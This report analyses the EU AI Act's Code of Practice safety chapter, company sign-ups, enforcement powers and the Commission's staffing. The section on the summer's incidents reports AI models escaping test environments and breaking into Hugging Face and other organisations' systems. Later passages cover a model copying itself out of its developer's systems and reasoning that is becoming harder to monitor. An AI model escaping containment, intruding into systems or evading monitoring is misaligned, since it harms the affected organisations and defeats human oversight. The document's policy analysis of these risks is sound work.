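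The letter covered the whole Code, but its two main demands concerned safety. The signatories wanted compulsory third-party testing, which the final chapter requires with two exceptions. They also wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, a figure the nine endorsed two weeks later. The drafters and these critics largely agreed on what enforcement would need.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

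The fundamental rights dispute was specifically about the safety chapter. In the third draft, the chairs left fundamental rights out of the list of risks that every provider must assess. Seven members of the European Parliament protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, all seven had been rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs for the AI Act, meaning they had handled the law for Parliament or their political groups. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), the negotiators objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", which "was never the intention" of the deal they had made.

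According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters explained that developers cannot know all the ways other companies will use a general-purpose model, so responsibility should lie with the companies building on it. This is persuasive for something like a hiring tool. The model's developer may not know the employer, the job or the data on past applicants, and the company selling the tool can test it for discrimination much more easily.

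But a cyberattack also depends on how someone uses a model, and the chapter requires every provider to assess that risk. The better argument for treating cyberattacks differently from discrimination is the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can discriminate against job applicants, but they are less likely to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack. Mass surveillance is a harder case, since more capable models could make it much more effective.

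The final chapter kept the drafters' approach, though the Commission may take a broader view. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published when enforcement began, lists "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the chapter's four specified risks as something providers of the most advanced models must address. A news announcement does not change the chapter, but signatories have agreed to interpret it in line with AI Office guidance, so formal guidance could make fundamental rights more central to how the chapter is applied.

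### How many providers should the chapter cover?

The nine wrote that they had repeatedly told the AI Office they were drafting for about 5 to 15 providers. They named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports keeping the group of providers small, because it refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But the Act's computing threshold, 10^25 operations, stays the same as the technology improves.

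As a rough calculation, suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. Reaching the threshold then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. If a later chip does four times as much work for the same price, the cost falls to about $3.5 million, which many more companies could afford. Meanwhile, the leading developers might be using 100 times as much computing power. A model just over the threshold would then no longer be among the most advanced, but the Act would still presume that it carried systemic risk.

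The nine cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. There may be fewer providers than that, since one company can release many models, but even a few dozen would be well above the number the nine had planned for. Smaller companies would have to find independent evaluators and write detailed reports, and the AI Office would have to read every report.

The drafters suggested several remedies:

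- raising the threshold;
- giving providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption of systemic risk;
- exploring thresholds based on capabilities or other factors besides computing power;
- announcing that the Commission would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the time.

Under the last proposal, if "frontier" always means the newest models, older or cheaper ones could be exempt from the duties while remaining dangerous. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon does not become safer when a more capable model appears. The drafters' reading follows the Act's definition but does not remove this danger.

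The European Commission had not changed the threshold by July 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expected providers to have checked the systemic-risk criteria themselves by the time it sent its first formal information requests on 24 August.

### What the Commission did about the drafters' requests

The nine's other requests were about whether the Commission could run the system they had designed. By December 2026, the Commission had made the most progress on the whistleblower channel and fallen furthest short on safety staff.

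| Request in July 2025 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular reviews, for example every two years | No evidence found of a fixed cycle |
| Duties limited to about 5 to 15 providers | Computing threshold unchanged as of July 2026 |
| A dedicated whistleblower channel | Open since November 2025 |
| 100 staff in the AI safety unit | About 40 |
| 200 staff implementing the Act overall | More than 140 in the whole AI Office |
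| A technical foresight unit | No evidence found of a unit, but the AI Office presents reviews of AI developments |
| More international engagement | Commission seeking a global agreement |

A two-year cycle would put the first review in July 2027, so the Commission has not missed a date. The drafters wanted these reviews to be lighter than the original nine-month process, and they wanted to allow emergency updates in very rare cases. They also asked for continuing guidance on how to comply. The Commission's October 2026 report on how companies should allocate responsibility for risk is an example.

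*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that employees, contractors, shareholders and others with a professional connection to a provider can use the tool to report anonymously in any official EU language. But users had no legal protection under the Act until August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, so for about eight months anyone whose employer identified them risked retaliation. An anonymous form also does not by itself provide the other measures the nine had asked for, which were response deadlines, options for going public and clear rules on disclosing trade secrets, all equal to those of national reporting channels.

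Figures for the AI Office's safety unit vary slightly. Before enforcement began, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people, which would have roughly doubled the unit if all of them had joined it. But a New York Times article from late September, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), still put the unit at about 40, so the 38 may largely have been the existing team. The office's 140 staff are also not directly comparable with the 200 drafters, because the office also promotes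 AI innovation and adoption.

The drafters cared about the expertise of staff as well as their number. They wanted the Commission to copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which approached leading researchers directly, paid them well above normal government rates and hired quickly. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement. These experts can advise on difficult cases, but the AI Office still needs staff to examine companies' reports. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, a group of organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament warned EU leaders in November 2026 that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and called for more capacity to verify them.

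The foresight unit was meant to solve a related problem. The nine had seen AI Office staff always working to urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow the most advanced AI research and work out what it meant for the office. By November 2026, the office was doing at least part of this work. It presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders. The AI Board received a technological review two days later.

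International work on AI safety has become more visible, especially since the summer's incidents involving AI agents. Uuk reported that Finland and Norway have proposed a global AI safety watchdog, which 20 more countries and the EU support. Virkkunen has also pursued an agreement through the G7, G20 and UN despite US resistance. Companies' confidential reports would give the AI Office unusual insight into how they manage risk, and the nine drafters had also asked it to use that knowledge in more technical work with other governments, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear from the Commission's diplomatic campaign whether the AI Office has started doing so.

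## Which companies signed, and what has that meant in practice?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 other providers signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. The AI Act applies to all of them either way, so signing mainly affects how each company shows that it complies.

| Response | How it shows compliance on safety | How it shows compliance on transparency and copyright |
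|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code (21 providers) | By following the chapter | By following the other two chapters |
| Signed the safety chapter only (xAI) | By following the chapter | By other adequate means |
| Signed nothing (Meta and others) | By other adequate means | By other adequate means |

### The companies that signed everything

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed the 15 others as AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that the AI Office also expects to monitor, was not listed.

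The safety chapter affects only some of the 21 signatories. Its commitments matter only for models with systemic risk, and many of the signatories are small or specialised firms. A provider with no such model can still sign the chapter.

The Commission mainly offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. In July 2025, Anthropic gave a different reason for signing, saying that the Code would advance transparency, safety and accountability. Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the Act and the Code risked slowing AI development in Europe, and objected in particular to departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets applies directly to the safety chapter, under which the AI Office receives companies' Frameworks and Model Reports almost entirely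 unredacted.

Signatories did not have to meet every commitment as soon as they signed. In its answers to questions about signing, the European Commission accepted that some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, would take time. It said the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission's reason, that the Code had only just come out, was much weaker a year later.

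The AI Office also chairs a forum for signatories, the Signatory Taskforce, to help them apply the Code consistently. Much of the chapter depends on words such as "appropriate", so signatories benefit from discussing their meaning regularly with the regulator. These discussions also give the companies another channel to the AI Office, after civil society groups complained about unequal access during the drafting.

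A signatory can withdraw at any time and would have to decide whether to sign each updated version of the Code. The Commission has said that the AI Office will review the text at least every two years, the interval the drafters suggested.

Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported on 31 July that OpenAI had published its own account of how its safety, security and transparency work lined up with the Code as enforcement approached. The account appeared ten days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company's systems.

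### Why Meta refused

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign. Shah reports in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* that Meta said the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan also said that Meta shared the concerns of European companies that had asked for a pause.

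The second objection has some basis. Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model, but it does not mention risk tiers set in advance, evaluators who are financially independent of the company, or an executive who monitors risk without also running research. The usual reply is that the Act asked for a code because Article 55 is short, and that signing the code is voluntary. Such a code can reasonably describe good practice in more detail than the law does.

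That reply is weakened by the Code's effect on companies that refuse to sign it. The Commission expects a non-signatory to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's. A company that thinks one of the Code's measures goes beyond what the law requires can say so, but it may still have to explain why it left the measure out.

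The complaint about uncertainty is a less convincing reason not to sign. Signatories face some uncertainty too, because following the chapter does not prove compliance. But a non-signatory has to work out for itself what "adequate" cybersecurity means and then persuade the AI Office that it is right. The Commission has also warned non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because it will know less about how they work.

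One likely subject for Meta is loss of control, the risk missing from its safety framework in July 2025. Unless Meta has since added it, the company would need to show that it deals with the risk another way or argue that the Act does not require it to.

Meta had still not signed by 30 July 2026, just before enforcement began, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

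### Why xAI signed one chapter

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter because it "supports AI safety". It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach.

xAI's decision is modest evidence in the drafters' favour. A company that was openly hostile to much of the EU's approach still found their chapter acceptable, at a time when many critics were attacking the Code as a whole. The signature does not show how well xAI has followed the chapter since.

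On copyright and transparency, xAI, like Meta, must show that it complies by other means. News reports now call the company SpaceXAI, but the Commission still listed its signature under the old name in September 2026.

### What the Commission can now do

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not punish anyone for breaching them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, require companies to reduce risks and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). McNeil reported that it can also interview a company's staff during an investigation and, in the most serious cases, cut off access to the EU market.

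The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, and one with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

Enforcement usually begins with questions from the European Commission. A company must answer a formal request for information. If it doesn't, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to respond. Complaints can also start an inquiry, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for companies that build products on someone else's model and suspect that the model's provider is breaking the rules.

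Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use them early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to focus its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. The 38 extra posts reported in July depend on the EU's 2027 budget, which may explain why the safety unit had not visibly grown by the autumn.

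Large fines would also create political problems for the EU. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate.

### The summer's incidents

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not know which model the agent ran on. On 21 July, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

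Other developers had similar problems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google announced in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model. Signing therefore did not prevent such incidents at three of the Code's most prominent signatories. This does not show that signing makes no difference, because there are too few cases and most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves.

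The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face break-in with "silence". Europe had said little publicly, but Foo (2026) of Reuters reported senior officials as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both privately told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them. The companies were still sending information, and the officials left open whether they would "follow up more formally".

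The officials did not say exactly when each company reported. This matters because the chapter allows only five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Did the companies have to report?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required any report. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and these incidents happened during tests. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, that the exemption probably puts the Hugging Face break-in outside the reporting rules, but Bastians and Herbosch consider it reportable.

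The case for reporting is stronger because one of the two models OpenAI's agent used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. As the Digital SME Alliance pointed out, OpenAI therefore had to secure it and report serious incidents. An exemption for work done before release is a poor fit for a model that customers are already using. Under the chapter, a reasonable suspicion that Sol contributed would be enough to require a report, even if the unreleased model did most of the damage, as OpenAI could argue.

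For Anthropic, the answer also depends on which Claude models it was testing and whether they were already on the EU market. Both companies told the Commission anyway, so the disagreement had little practical effect in July. It would matter much more if an unreleased model escaped on its own and its developer decided it had no duty to report.

The Commission may not need to rely on the reporting rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this theory some support because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development, release and use. But Article 2(8) exempts some development work from the whole Act, including Article 55. The Commission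 would have to argue either that the tests fell outside the exemption or that the failure concerned models already on the market.

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July took place before the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August. The duties already applied, but the companies could contest a penalty for something that was over by then. The Commission would probably find it easier to penalise weaknesses in their risk assessments or security that continued after that date.

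### How the Commission responded

The first formal requests went out in the last week of August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety. The Commission asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitored a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

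Most of the safety questions correspond to measures in the chapter, including the unusual idea that a model might copy itself out of its developer's systems, so a signatory should already have much of the material for its answers. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close contact with some for months. This could be the lighter treatment the Commission had promised signatories, but she did not name the providers that received letters.

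The AI Office sent formal requests to two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German news agency report, shows that the requests were public by 9 October. On the same day, the AI Act's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on AI systems that help to improve AI, according to the European Commission.

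In late November, Uuk noted that a Commission spokesperson had said the questions to the two companies covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI itself had disclosed in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that monitoring the model's reasoning had become less reliable, Martino Lena wrote, but the company released the model anyway and treated its alignment as the main safeguard. The chapter does not automatically forbid such a decision, but OpenAI must justify it in its Model Report.

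On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission did not confirm this. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine against either company, although some articles had described the October requests as an investigation.

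Four months is a short time for a new regulator to build a case against two large companies, particularly when the law is unclear. But the campaigners who wrote to EU leaders in November also urged them to make sure the Commission followed up its requests with its other powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies.

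### Can the AI Office compare what companies send?

Even when companies follow the chapter, the AI Office may struggle to tell how dangerous one company's model is compared with another's. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that providers' tests of whether models could help someone cause biological harm use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the results are difficult to compare. Markus Anderljung, one of the chapter's vice-chairs, is a former deputy director of GovAI.

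The way a company scores its tests can affect which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes in capability tests, according to Martino Lena. This is cautious because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 dangerous biology questions right, gets 40 wrong and refuses the other 20. It scores 60% under OpenAI's rule but only 40% if refusals count as failures. If two companies both set a risk tier's threshold at 50%, the same model would need stronger safeguards at the company that counted refusals as successes than at one that counted them as failures.

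GovAI also found that companies had mostly tested the standard versions of their models and gave less consistent attention to "trusted access" programmes, in which approved users such as biologists may get a version with fewer restrictions. The AI Office has limited insight into what happens inside a company when staff discover a new biological risk, before or after release.

The report makes nine recommendations, including a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks and a specific response for each capability threshold. Providers could adopt some of these now, because the chapter lets them choose their methods. Others would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.
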